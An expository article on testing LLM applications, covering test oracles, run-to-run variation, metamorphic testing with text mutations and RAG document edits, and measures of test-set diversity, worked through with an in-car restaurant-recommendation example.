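# Generating test inputs for LLM applications: text mutation, model-written inputs, and the trade-off between diversity and verifiability

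## What a test of an LLM application consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. An LLM application is software that passes the user's words to an LLM, usually with instructions and retrieved data, and then returns the model's output or acts on it. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and the voice assistants in newer cars. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) define the term similarly in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, and one of their case studies is an in-car assistant that recommends places to drive to.

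Suppose a driver asks the assistant, "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4". The reply consists of a sentence and a structured record. The LLM writes the sentence for the driver, for instance saying that it has found Trattoria Pizzeria nearby and offering directions. The application usually fetches the record from a database, and it gives the venue's category, cuisine, address, price level and rating (4.5, say). The reply is correct if the record fits the request and the sentence fits the record. But the assistant can ignore the minimum rating and send the driver to a place with 3.5 stars, or it can invent a restaurant that no database contains. Sorokin and colleagues list other possible failures, including offensive wording and a route that nobody can drive.

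The assistant is the system under test here, meaning the application or model whose behaviour the tests examine. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits an LLM application into three layers: a shell of ordinary code (interfaces, retries, calls to outside tools), an orchestration layer that assembles the prompt, and the model itself. An error such as a wrong restaurant can originate in any of them. For example, if the shell garbles the driver's position, the model may reason correctly about the wrong town. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats every change of model, prompt or sampling setting as a new system under test, because each may change the response to the same input. On that view, a test result holds for only one configuration, and the tests have to be rerun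 after an upgrade.

The test input is the text that the tester gives the system, plus any accompanying context. For the restaurant request, the context includes the car's position and the list of venues. The same request has different correct answers in Milan and Munich, and in a village with no Italian restaurant the system should say that there is none.

### The oracle problem

The test then needs a way to decide whether the output is correct, which software testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the word to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Running the function on 1900 is easy, but whoever checks the result must already know that 1900 was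 not a leap year. That is easy to find out, but for most real programs nobody has the answers ready, and working them out by hand can take as much effort as the program was meant to save.

Barr and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing real oracles with a perfect one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right verdict but is unavailable outside trivial cases. A real oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that D(a) implies G(a) for any observed behaviour a. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that G(a) implies D(a). Real oracles generally cannot be both. An unsound oracle produces misses, in which a faulty output passes, and an incomplete one produces false alarms, in which correct behaviour fails the test. (The terms "miss" and "false alarm" come from decision theory; *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* applies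 them to oracles.) Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a false alarm in its practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. On a flight-booking task in a public benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark scored it as a failure.

LLM applications make the problem worse. The standard check in ordinary software compares the actual output with the expected one and fails the test if they differ. Ma and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work when one input has many valid outputs. For example, two differently worded sentences about the same trattoria are both right, and so are recommendations of two different trattorias if both have at least four stars.

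### Four kinds of oracle

Testers of LLM applications get around this with four kinds of oracle, each of which needs something different from the tester.

| Oracle | Applied to the restaurant request | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Compare the recommended venue with one that the tester recorded in advance | A correct answer for this exact input, and a way to recognise other correct ones |
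| Relation between outputs | Reword the request; if the assistant found a venue the first time, it should find one the second time | Two or more related inputs and a rule linking their outputs |
| Verifier | A program looks the venue up and checks that it exists, is Italian and has a rating of at least 4 | Output that a program can read, and the conditions of the request in formal terms |
| Judge | Another LLM reads the request and the reply and grades them | Clear criteria, and evidence that its grades match those of competent people |

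Their weaknesses differ too. A single reference answer causes a false alarm whenever the assistant picks another good restaurant. A relation between outputs, which testers call a metamorphic relation, needs no correct answer, so it also passes an assistant that makes the same mistake twice. The verifier is the strictest of the four about cuisine and rating, but it can't check whether the spoken sentence was rude. A judge can assess any output, but its verdicts are only as good as the information it is given.

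Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which LLMs write or act as oracles for conventional software. They distinguish the mechanism that produces a verdict from the authority behind it, meaning whatever one would point to if somebody disputed the verdict. The term "LLM as a judge" describes only the mechanism. If the judge is given the venue database, its verdict rests on that database; otherwise it rests on what the judge learned in training, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular trattoria exists.

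In practice, testers combine different kinds of checks. Sorokin and colleagues compare the structured record with the request, condition by condition, and have a judge grade the sentence on whether it addresses the request, how directly it does so, and whether it offers a next step. Each part gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.75 on either counts as a failure. Checking only the record would miss some failures, since a perfect record can come with a useless sentence. Anthropic's guide gives the reverse case, in which an agent says it has booked the flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

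A graded score can also miss failures. In the published formula, the venue type has weight 2 and every other condition has weight 1. The restaurant request has three conditions (type, cuisine, rating), so an assistant that ignored only the rating would apparently lose at most a quarter of the score. If so, its score would be no lower than the 0.75 threshold, and this oracle would pass one of the plainest failures in the example. A strict check that required every condition to hold would catch the failure, but it would also treat a restaurant rated 3.9 the same as an invented one.

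When none of the four oracles is good enough, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues treat human judgement as the last resort in testing generally because of its cost.

### Why one run is weak evidence

An LLM application can give different outputs for the same input, partly because the model usually picks each word with some randomness. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of whether LLM agents notice that their memories are out of date, lists further causes: nondeterminism in the serving software, request batching, and differences between the endpoints that host a model. Setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero therefore reduces the variation but does not reliably remove it.

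How much results vary between runs depends heavily on the model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents diagnosed the same 90 failures in cloud software three times. With GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier model, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% across the three runs, and two agents solved 32–36% of the cases in some runs but not in all. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7–8%.

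If the in-car assistant ignores the rating one time in four, a single run passes with probability 0.75. Assuming the runs are independent, three runs all pass with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, so a tester who runs the request three times has about a 58% chance of seeing the fault. A 95% chance takes eleven runs. A single failure is enough to show the fault, provided the oracle is right.

Dobslaw and colleagues build this into their definition of an oracle. An atomic oracle assesses one output. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle to several observations and combines the results by a stated rule. The observations may come from repeating the same input, varying the wording or settings, or asking the judge again about the same output. The rule may fail the test after one bad result, which would suit invented restaurants, or set a threshold, such as eight passes out of ten, which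 would suit a complaint like wordiness. It may also report the whole spread of results without deciding whether the test passes. They count a metamorphic relation as a limited aggregated oracle because its verdict depends on more than one output. They examined six widely used open-source testing tools (Opik, DeepEval, RAGAs, Promptfoo, Phoenix and Giskard) and found none with explicit support for combining repeated runs of one input. The tools report pass rates over a whole dataset, but those rates mix variation between inputs with variation between runs of the same input.

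Repetition helps with an inconsistent judge as well, though how much is needed varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of fifty verdicts on the same item 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took eleven verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 774 agent runs into three categories, a single verdict matched the majority of eight 97.7% of the time. Both figures measure only whether a judge agrees with itself. Repetition does not correct a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer.

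### Where the inputs come from

The simplest source of inputs is a fixed list, which a team writes once and reuses. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and a list that never changes is the natural way to notice that an update has broken something. Sorokin and colleagues give two reasons why a fixed list is not enough. Published test items can end up in the training data of the model under test, so a good score may reflect recall. Users also phrase things in more ways than any list can hold. Sorokin and colleagues describe a navigation request using 13 features, such as cuisine, price, rating, politeness, slang and dropped words, each with a handful of values. That gives 11,664,000 combinations, not counting differences in wording within a combination. A thousand hand-written requests would cover fewer than one in ten thousand of them. Many combinations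 are surely redundant, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

This has led to interest in producing inputs automatically, which is done in two main ways. Text mutation edits an existing input, the seed input, by a rule or with a rewriting model. It might turn the driver's request into "hm, direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4 please". In model-based generation, another LLM, the generator, writes the input. Given a short description of the assistant, it might write a request from a driver who wants somewhere decent to eat with visiting in-laws who will only eat pasta.

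The terms "mutation" and "model-based" already mean something else in software engineering. In mutation testing, engineers plant small faults in the program under test. Wang's *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) works in that tradition, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes its purpose, which is to learn whether a set of tests fails on the faulty versions. Text mutation changes the input and leaves the program as it is. Model-based testing, in the older sense, derives tests from a formal model of what the system should do, such as a diagram of its states and the permitted moves between them. Such a model can also serve as an oracle, and Barr and colleagues found that 317 of 694 publications on test oracles concerned formal specifications. The "model" in model-based generation is an LLM, which supplies no such specification.

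Testers want their inputs to be diverse and verifiable. Diversity is how widely a set of inputs covers what the system could receive, in wording, content and task, and there are several competing ways to measure it. Verifiability is how reliably an oracle can tell a correct output for an input from an incorrect one. A good rule of thumb from Anthropic's guide is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same pass or fail verdict.

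The two requests above show the trade-off between diversity and verifiability. The edited request is barely new, but the tester knows exactly what the assistant should do with it, because adding "hm" and "please" doesn't change what kind of restaurant the user wants. The request about the in-laws might exercise parts of the assistant that no edit of the original would reach. But two experts could easily disagree about whether "decent" means a rating of 4, and then a reported failure might be a false alarm.

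*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how faulty test inputs produced a misleading result. Ballı was testing LLM judges in Turkish. Each test input paired a right answer with a wrong one, both written by an LLM, and the judge had to choose between them. A limit of five tokens (word fragments), meant for the judges' one-letter replies, was also applied to one of the generators and cut its wrong answers down to a few words. One judge's selection score was about 0.64 in Turkish, compared with 0.96 on an English benchmark. The gap remained when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and an experiment that swapped the generator seemed to confirm it. Ballı found the fault only by reading the raw items. With the limit corrected, the judge scored 1.00.

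Ballı then planted a comparable fault in wrong answers made by editing. The program was meant to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but it deliberately skipped 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original flagged all 20 and none of the others, without any model calls or reading. This result covers one pipeline and one type of fault. The comparison shows only whether a sentence was edited, so it would miss an edited sentence that reads oddly or happens to be true. The check is possible only because each new sentence has a known relation to an old one. Ballı does not call editing the better method overall, because text made by rule can be unnatural and covers only the kinds of change that its author thought to write.

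## Editing existing text and comparing the outputs

Ballı found the skipped sentences by knowing how each edited input related to its seed, and testers can use the same knowledge to judge outputs. If an edit preserves a request's meaning, the answer should stay the same, and if it changes one condition, the answer should change in a predictable way. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu about ordinary programs.

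### From a seed input to a verdict

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides the procedure into four phases. The tester first chooses a seed input, usually called the source input in this literature. It needs no reference answer, so any past user request will do. The tester then applies an edit, or mutation operator, to produce a follow-up input, runs the system on both inputs, and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relationship.

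Suppose an in-car assistant finds Trattoria Pizzeria for "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4". The tester adds "hm" and "please" to the request, and the assistant replies that there is no such restaurant nearby. The car has not moved and the venue list is the same, so one of the two replies must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which one.

Operators work on units of different sizes, and each can go wrong in its own way.

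| Operator | Follow-up to the restaurant request | How the edit can spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Character: swap, drop or add letters or spaces | "Direct me to an Itlaian restaurant, rated minimum 4" | The word becomes unrecognisable or turns into another word |
| Word: replace a word with a synonym, or insert one | "Guide me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4" | The synonym fits a different sense; "diner" for "restaurant" changes the venue type |
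| Sentence: add, remove or reorder sentences | "It has been raining all day. Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4" | The added sentence turns out to matter, for instance as a hint about parking |
| Paraphrase by an LLM | "Could you take me somewhere Italian with at least four stars?" | The new wording drops a condition, such as the exact rating |

Most character edits take only a few lines of code. Paraphrasing needs an LLM, which the tester prompts with an instruction and a few examples.

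Sentence-level operators can be elaborate. In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023) split a seed sentence into a grammatical core and optional phrases. From a sentence about a fire in Jacksonville, they keep "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire" and set aside the date and the clause about how the fire started. They then put the phrases back one at a time, along with variants of each, and save every intermediate sentence. One seed yields between 6.5 and 71.6 new tests on average, depending on the task, and about 95.7% of the reported failures were real. The tests are less useful than their number suggests, because dozens of variants of one sentence add little coverage, for reasons the next section explains.

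### Same answer, different answer

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication. Let f be the system under test and x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs. Then

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where R_i is the input relation and R_o the output relation. For paraphrasing, R_i is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". A violation is a case in which R_i is true and R_o is false. If R_i is false, the implication holds whatever the outputs are, and the test has no bearing on the system. Most of the trouble with text mutation comes from this. The testing program nearly always assumes that its edit made R_i true, and in natural language that assumption is often wrong.

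In one violation that Cho and colleagues found, GPT-4 had to decide whether a description of a man implied that he was performing. It answered "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. After a paraphrase it answered that the implication held. The relation expected the same answer and didn't get it. (The first answer was right, because the man could have been playing at home.)

Under other relations, the output should change. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, and a duplicate-question detector should label them as such. If the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in only one of them, the label should change to non-duplicate. In the restaurant example, the tester could replace "Italian" with "Thai" and expect the assistant to name another venue or report that there is none.

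The England example comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Their tool, CheckList, is one of the origins of this kind of testing for language systems. It arranges tests in a grid whose rows are linguistic abilities, such as handling negation, names or typos, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple example with a reference answer, which the other two types don't need. An invariance test applies an edit that should not change the answer, and a directional expectation test applies one that should change it in a known direction.

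Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on commercial sentiment services, which rate how positive a text is. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines changed the prediction of Google's service in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the service's score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. These services date from 2019, so the figures are now useful mainly for showing that unlabelled tweets were enough to find the faults. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

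Testers can also derive relations from knowledge bases or formal logic, which belongs with the methods that fix the answer first.

### Exact relations and linguistic ones

The problem with R_i doesn't arise for a program that squares numbers, where x² = (−x)² is a metamorphic relation. Changing the sign of x and comparing two numbers are both exact operations. As Cho and colleagues point out, a false alarm could therefore only mean that somebody wrote down a wrong relation.

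Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, have proved a whole set of such relations. An optimization model is a set of formulas from which a solver computes, say, the cheapest delivery plan, and LLMs now write these models from descriptions in words. Some properties hold for every correct model. More capacity can never make the best plan worse, for example, because every old plan remains available. In a typical report, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the result from 3,540 to 3,890, so the model had to be faulty. The tests flagged 0.0% of the faithful models. An earlier tester, which flags a model if the result moves by less than 5% under an extreme change, flagged 54.9% of the same models. (Li and Hai call tests without false alarms sound. In the terms of Barr and colleagues this is completeness.)

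Even proved relations have two limits. First, a model can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. The tests detected 56.1% of the core formulation errors, and they can't check a constraint that doesn't affect any of the plans they try. Second, the guarantee depends on knowing what each number in the description stands for, which an LLM has to work out from the text outside controlled experiments. Li and Hai examined flagged models that had still produced the right final value and traced only 23.2% of the flags to real defects. Much of the rest was noise from the LLM's reading of the description.

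Guessed relations can be wrong in formal settings as well. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a relation that an LLM wrote for libyaml, a library that reads the YAML configuration format. The relation holds only if adding blank space at the end of a file never changes the content. For certain kinds of text block it does, so the test reported a bug that wasn't there. A repair, also made with an LLM's help, removed the pattern shown in the examples, but other false alarms remained.

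Linguistic relations are inherently looser than this. "Replace the keywords with unrelated terms" can be implemented in more than one way, because a person or program has to decide which words are key and which terms are unrelated. Cho and colleagues regard such a relation as a guideline that different programs will implement differently.

### The LLMorph experiment

Cho and colleagues conducted the largest study of such relations on LLMs. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 with explicitly stated relations, and extracted 191 different relations for 24 language tasks. The most common output relation by far is that the two outputs should be equivalent. They implemented 36 of the relations in a tool called LLMorph, 15 as ordinary code and 21 by prompting an LLM.

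They used four tasks: answering a question about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities in a document. For each task, they drew 1,000 inputs from a public dataset. When an input had two parts, such as a passage and a question, they edited each part separately and then both together. They tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, and Hermes 2, an open model that also did the LLM-based editing. In total, they ran 561,267 test groups, each made up of a seed input and its follow-ups.

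Comparing the outputs was simple for tasks with fixed labels. For free text, the program used a small language model to turn each output into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were. Outputs counted as equivalent if their similarity was above 0.8 and as different if it was below 0.4.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o was told to answer a question using only a given passage, and to answer "unknown" if it could not tell. The passage says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after the program inserted some random spaces, it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues count the second answer as the fault because the passage doesn't support it, although glaciers do carve cirques. Checking the relation shows only that the two answers differ, so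 somebody still has to work out which one is wrong and by what standard.

On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of groups. The median was 15%, and rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%). Rates varied more between tasks than between models, from 12% for question answering to 32% for naming relations. All three models are from 2023 and 2024, so the 18% average can't be assumed to apply to current models.

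A violation rate is hard to interpret without the rate for unedited inputs. One of the 36 relations resubmits the input unchanged and requires equivalent outputs, so it can serve as a baseline, although Cho and colleagues don't use it as one. The models violated it in 10% of groups. The violation rate was 17% for inserting extra words, which was tested on the same four tasks in almost the same number of groups, and 37% for replacing words with others of the same category. More than half of the violations after word insertion may therefore be ordinary variation between runs or noise in the comparison.

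### What the relations missed

Because the datasets came with reference answers, Cho and colleagues could compare the two kinds of oracle on the same groups.

| | Source output correct by the reference answer | Source output wrong by the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

(The shares are rounded averages. The bottom row adds up to a little more than the 18% violation rate.)

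The source output was wrong in about 37% of groups, and the relations caught only about 27% of those errors. The rest passed because the model made a similar mistake on the edited input, as an assistant that always ignores the minimum rating would.

Even the 27% needs correcting. In the relation-naming task, about 87% of the source outputs counted as wrong, probably in large part because of how the reference answers were chosen. The dataset lists several valid relations for many pairs of entities, and Cho and colleagues picked one at random. Based on the published figures for the other three tasks, the share of wrong answers caught is under a fifth.

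Cho and colleagues put more weight on the 11% of groups in which the relation failed although the source output was right. They describe these as faults that testing with reference answers misses. Some surely are, since the fault is in the output for the edited input, which nobody had labelled. But if an edit preserves the meaning, the original reference answer also applies to the edited input, and a tester who had that answer could have checked the second output against it. The 11% also includes an unknown number of false alarms.

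Relations that expect a different answer can catch some consistent mistakes. Suppose the assistant names a venue rated 4.5, and the tester raises the minimum rating from 4 to 4.8. A correct assistant must now name another venue or report that there is none. An assistant that ignores ratings will name the same venue and fail. However, testers have to think of such an edit for each condition the system might ignore, whereas they can paraphrase any input.

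### False alarms

To find out how many violations were genuine, Cho and colleagues read three random violations from each combination of model, task and relation. This gave 967 cases (the paper also gives 937), which the three authors divided among themselves. About 62% were true positives, meaning that a person agreed the model had done something wrong.

It is tempting to multiply 18% by 62% and conclude that the models really failed in about 11% of groups. The sample doesn't allow this. Each combination contributed three cases whether it had produced five violations or five thousand, so the 62% is roughly an average over combinations and not over violations. If combination c has V_c violations and a share p_c of them is genuine, the genuine share overall is

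Σ V_c p_c / Σ V_c,

while the sample estimates the plain average of the p_c. Take two combinations, one with 1,000 violations of which 30% are genuine and one with 50 of which 94% are. The plain average is 62%, but only 33% of all the violations are genuine. With the two shares exchanged, the plain average is still 62% and the true figure is 91%. Cho and colleagues sampled in this way for a good reason, to keep a few relations with many violations from dominating the check. But three cases per combination are also too few to estimate each p_c and reweight.

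The most common cause of a false alarm was the edit itself. A relation for misspelled words turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably answer differently. Edits also caused false alarms when a relation expected a different answer but the edit changed too little to produce one.

Most other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of them arose because the similarity measure treated "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance as different answers. In naming relations, 24% arose because more than one answer was right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

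Whether an edit is harmless can also depend on the task, and fewer edits are neutral when the output is more fine-grained. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't change the meaning of a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise the sentiment score, which LLMorph compares to within 0.1. Zheng and colleagues use nearly the same edit, "good" to "excellent", to illustrate a relation that expects the same answer. This works because their imagined system has only three labels, and both sentences are positive.

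Running the tests again doesn't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violating groups nine more times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in six or more. They conclude that LLM inconsistency is not a major concern, which seems generous when nearly three-quarters of the violations disappeared at least once. They also reran only the groups that had failed the first time, so we don't know how many of the groups that passed would have failed on a second run.

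Of the false alarms caused by a bad edit, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. This makes sense, because a model that reads a changed question correctly will answer the changed question every time. A tester who keeps only reproducible failures would therefore keep a larger share of the broken tests than of the genuine faults.

False alarms matter less when the method is used to compare versions of a system. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations suited to their own system, rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watch for changes in the violation rate. If the edited inputs stay the same between versions, a broken edit will tend to raise the same alarm before and after, so the difference will mostly reflect the system. This works less well after a large upgrade, since a better model may be more likely to detect that an edit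 changed the meaning.

### How often an edit breaks the input

*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), which predates the current LLMs, applied four editing techniques, including CheckList, to five datasets and produced 8,000 test cases. The systems under test failed 3,262 of them. To measure the damage done by the edits, Huang and colleagues drew 100 of these failures from each dataset and had three crowd workers judge each one.

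The edit had failed to preserve the meaning in 71% of these cases, and 57% read unnaturally. Only 15% were free of both problems. In 44% the correct label itself had changed, so the reported error was a false alarm. In one case a question about leaving a phone plugged in after it is fully "charged" became a question about a phone that is fully "indicted". The two words are synonyms, but only in a courtroom. In another a "frustrating patchwork" became a "sparkling patchwork" while the program went on expecting a negative verdict. (Huang and colleagues put the genuine errors among the 8,000 at 1,435, but that is 44% of 3,262 and so looks like the number of false alarms. The remaining 56% would be about 1,827, and since the sample took equal numbers from each dataset, that is rough too.)

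The share of bad edits among failures is higher than among edits in general, because a bad edit makes even a correct system appear to fail. Let b be the share of edits that change the right answer, c the chance that the system's output then changes as well, and e the violation rate on sound edits. The share of violations that are false alarms is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)e).

Suppose 5% of edits are bad and the output changes in 90% of those cases. If the system violates the relation on 10% of the sound edits, about 32% of the alarms are false. If a better system violates it on only 1%, about 83% of the alarms are false. The same edits therefore produce a higher share of false alarms as the system improves, so a false-alarm rate from 2022 or 2024 may be too low for a current model unless the edits have improved as well.

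One remedy is to check each edit before using it. Ordinary similarity measures are poor at detecting changes in meaning, because one changed word barely affects the score of a long sentence and because opposites occur in similar contexts. In the language model BERT, for example, the vectors for "accept" and "reject" have a similarity of 0.846. Huang and colleagues' checker, AEON, therefore compares short stretches of text around each edit as well as the whole sentence. It also estimates how natural the edited text reads. Filtering with AEON cut the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%.

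In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) update this approach for small models trained for a single job, such as sorting bug reports. They find the word that most influences the model's output by masking words and measuring the effect, then either delete it by rule or have an LLM replace it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". They also test inserting misleading words, again by rule or by LLM. An automatic check keeps only edits whose meaning matches the original in both directions and whose wording isn't much less natural.

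On film reviews, deleting the influential word changed one model's verdict in 17.57% of cases, but the meaning check reduced this apparent failure rate to 1.71%. The first figure is too high, and the second is probably too low because the check seems to reject many valid edits. People judged a sample of 383 edits. Among those on which the check could be scored, it had rejected 108, and people thought 66 of these had kept the right label. They agreed with the check on 94.7% of the edits it accepted.

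People's verdicts also separate the two kinds of editing:

| Edit | Keeps the right label | Reads fluently | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM weakens the influential word | 89.8% | 95.5% | 74.1% |
| LLM inserts a misleading word | 78.1% | 77.0% | 41.3% |
| Rule inserts a word at the start | 81.1% | 42.1% | 23.9% |
| Rule deletes the influential word | 73.7% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Rule inserts a word at random | 81.0% | 21.7% | 8.6% |

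The last column supports Chen and Besenk's conclusion that LLM-written edits are better, but the edits differ much less in whether they keep the right label than in whether they read fluently. How much fluency matters depends on the application. An essay grader may never receive such broken sentences, but the in-car assistant constantly gets clipped and garbled requests, so a clumsy sentence with an unchanged meaning can be a fair test for it.

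An LLM-written edit took about 4.71 seconds, including the check, and a rule-based one about 0.22. Dividing these times by the share of edits that were usable gives roughly 6 seconds per usable edit for the best LLM method and about 1 second for rule-based deletion. The advantage of using an LLM is that a person has to read fewer edits, about four to find three usable ones, compared with about fifteen for rule-based deletion.

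LLM editors can also make bad edits that are perfectly grammatical. One of Chen and Besenk's example insertions changes praise for a film's "fresh perspective" to praise for a "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The edited text scores within the limits of the automatic check, but many readers would no longer call it a positive review.

### Editing the documents instead of the question

Many LLM applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system cuts its documents into passages ("chunks"), finds those closest to the question, and gives them to the LLM with the question. The documents are part of the input, so a tester can edit them without changing the question.

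Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) define 11 operators of this kind in *When Knowledge Changes*. Six add something to the text, such as typos, code fragments, irrelevant sentences or a false statement that contradicts the original. Three split the documents into chunks differently, and two change the retrieval settings. Where possible, each operator works on both the stored documents before chunking and the retrieved passages just before the LLM reads them. Kim et al. took 300 questions from each of five datasets and produced 28,500 altered versions in total, with GPT-5-mini as the answering model.

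In one test, the system had correctly answered that a runner's main obstacle in training was a minor ankle sprain. Kim and colleagues then moved the boundaries between the chunks without changing the document's text. The system retrieved a different chunk and answered that the obstacle was balancing training with a full-time job. In another test, the answer should have changed after they inserted a false statement about a yoga studio's new offering, but the system repeated its old answer.

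Violation rates averaged between 4.9% and 10.2%, depending on the dataset and where the edit was made. Typos and formatting noise had relatively little effect. Edits in the two places exposed largely different faults, with an overlap of only 12–18% on four of the five datasets, so a tester who edits only the retrieved passages will miss many failures that begin in retrieval.

Kim and colleagues check whether each edit had its intended effect. An LLM judge first decides whether the evidence needed for the answer is still intact in the altered version, and that decision determines whether the test expects the same answer or a different one. This addresses the problem of R_i but relies on the judge being right. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the judge 93–95% of the time. In seven of the eight disputed cases, the judge had accepted two answers as equivalent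 and the people had not, for example "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023". Only 4% of the sample were violations, compared with 9.1% in the full set for that dataset, so the check provides little evidence of how often a reported violation is real.

Inserted contradictions produced the highest violation rates, up to 27.6%, but the right behaviour is also least clear in these cases. Under the relation, the system should adopt the new claim or point out the conflict, so the yoga answer counts as a fault. Yet when Kim and colleagues tried a stronger model as a repair, they described a case as unrepaired because the model had adopted an inserted claim that contradicted the true answer. A company would want the system to adopt the new claim if it had just updated its manual, but not if somebody had tampered with its documents. The right behaviour therefore depends on which document is authoritative,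 which the relation doesn't specify.

Kim and colleagues also checked their verdicts against reference answers. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real faults found with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.927 on one dataset and 1.000 on the other four. This is far better than LLMorph, which caught 27% of wrong answers, mainly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before any edit. This filter removed every case in which the system was wrong both before and after the edit. They acknowledge that it makes the two checks overlap, and that a perfect score is to be expected on the four financial datasets, where answers are single numbers. The filter requires reference answers, so a team without them can run the same edits on its own documents but can't apply the filter.

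## How the diversity of a test set is measured

A method that turns one seed sentence into dozens of tests, like that of Ji and colleagues, produces a large test set without necessarily producing a varied one. Here are two small sets of requests for the in-car assistant:

| Restaurant set | Mixed set |
|---|---|
| Find me a good trattoria | Find me a good trattoria |
| Find me a nice pizzeria | Find me a nice hotel |
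| Find me a decent osteria | Find me a decent garage |
| Find me a pleasant ristorante | Find me a pleasant beach |

All four requests in the restaurant set are for roughly the same thing, and most testers would prefer the mixed set. Whether the mixed set also gets a higher diversity score depends on what the score measures.

### Word overlap

*Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, introduced a widely used score called Self-BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of a sentence's words and short word sequences also appear in reference sentences. Self-BLEU scores each sentence against the rest of its own set S and takes the average:

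Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, S without s), summed over every sentence s in S.

A lower score means a more diverse set. In both sets above, each request shares three of its five words ("find", "me", "a") and two of its four word pairs ("find me", "me a") with the others. BLEU computed only on words and word pairs is the geometric mean of these two fractions, √(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55. All eight requests get this score, so both sets score 0.55.

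Self-BLEU scores also depend on the length of the word sequences compared. In Texygen's comparison, the generators SeqGAN and TextGAN score 0.950 and 0.942 with sequences of up to two words, so TextGAN looks slightly more diverse. With sequences of up to five words they score 0.489 and 0.746, and SeqGAN looks far more diverse. A set of random words with no overlap would score as more diverse than either. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also cites a report that Self-BLEU is poor at detecting mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing a few kinds of text. This is a serious weakness for measuring test sets, because LLMs asked for test inputs tend to repeat themselves.

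### Categories and embeddings

One way to measure content directly is to sort the inputs into categories and compute the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of inputs in category c. By type of destination, the restaurant set has a single category and an entropy of 0 bits. The mixed set has four equal categories and an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four requests.

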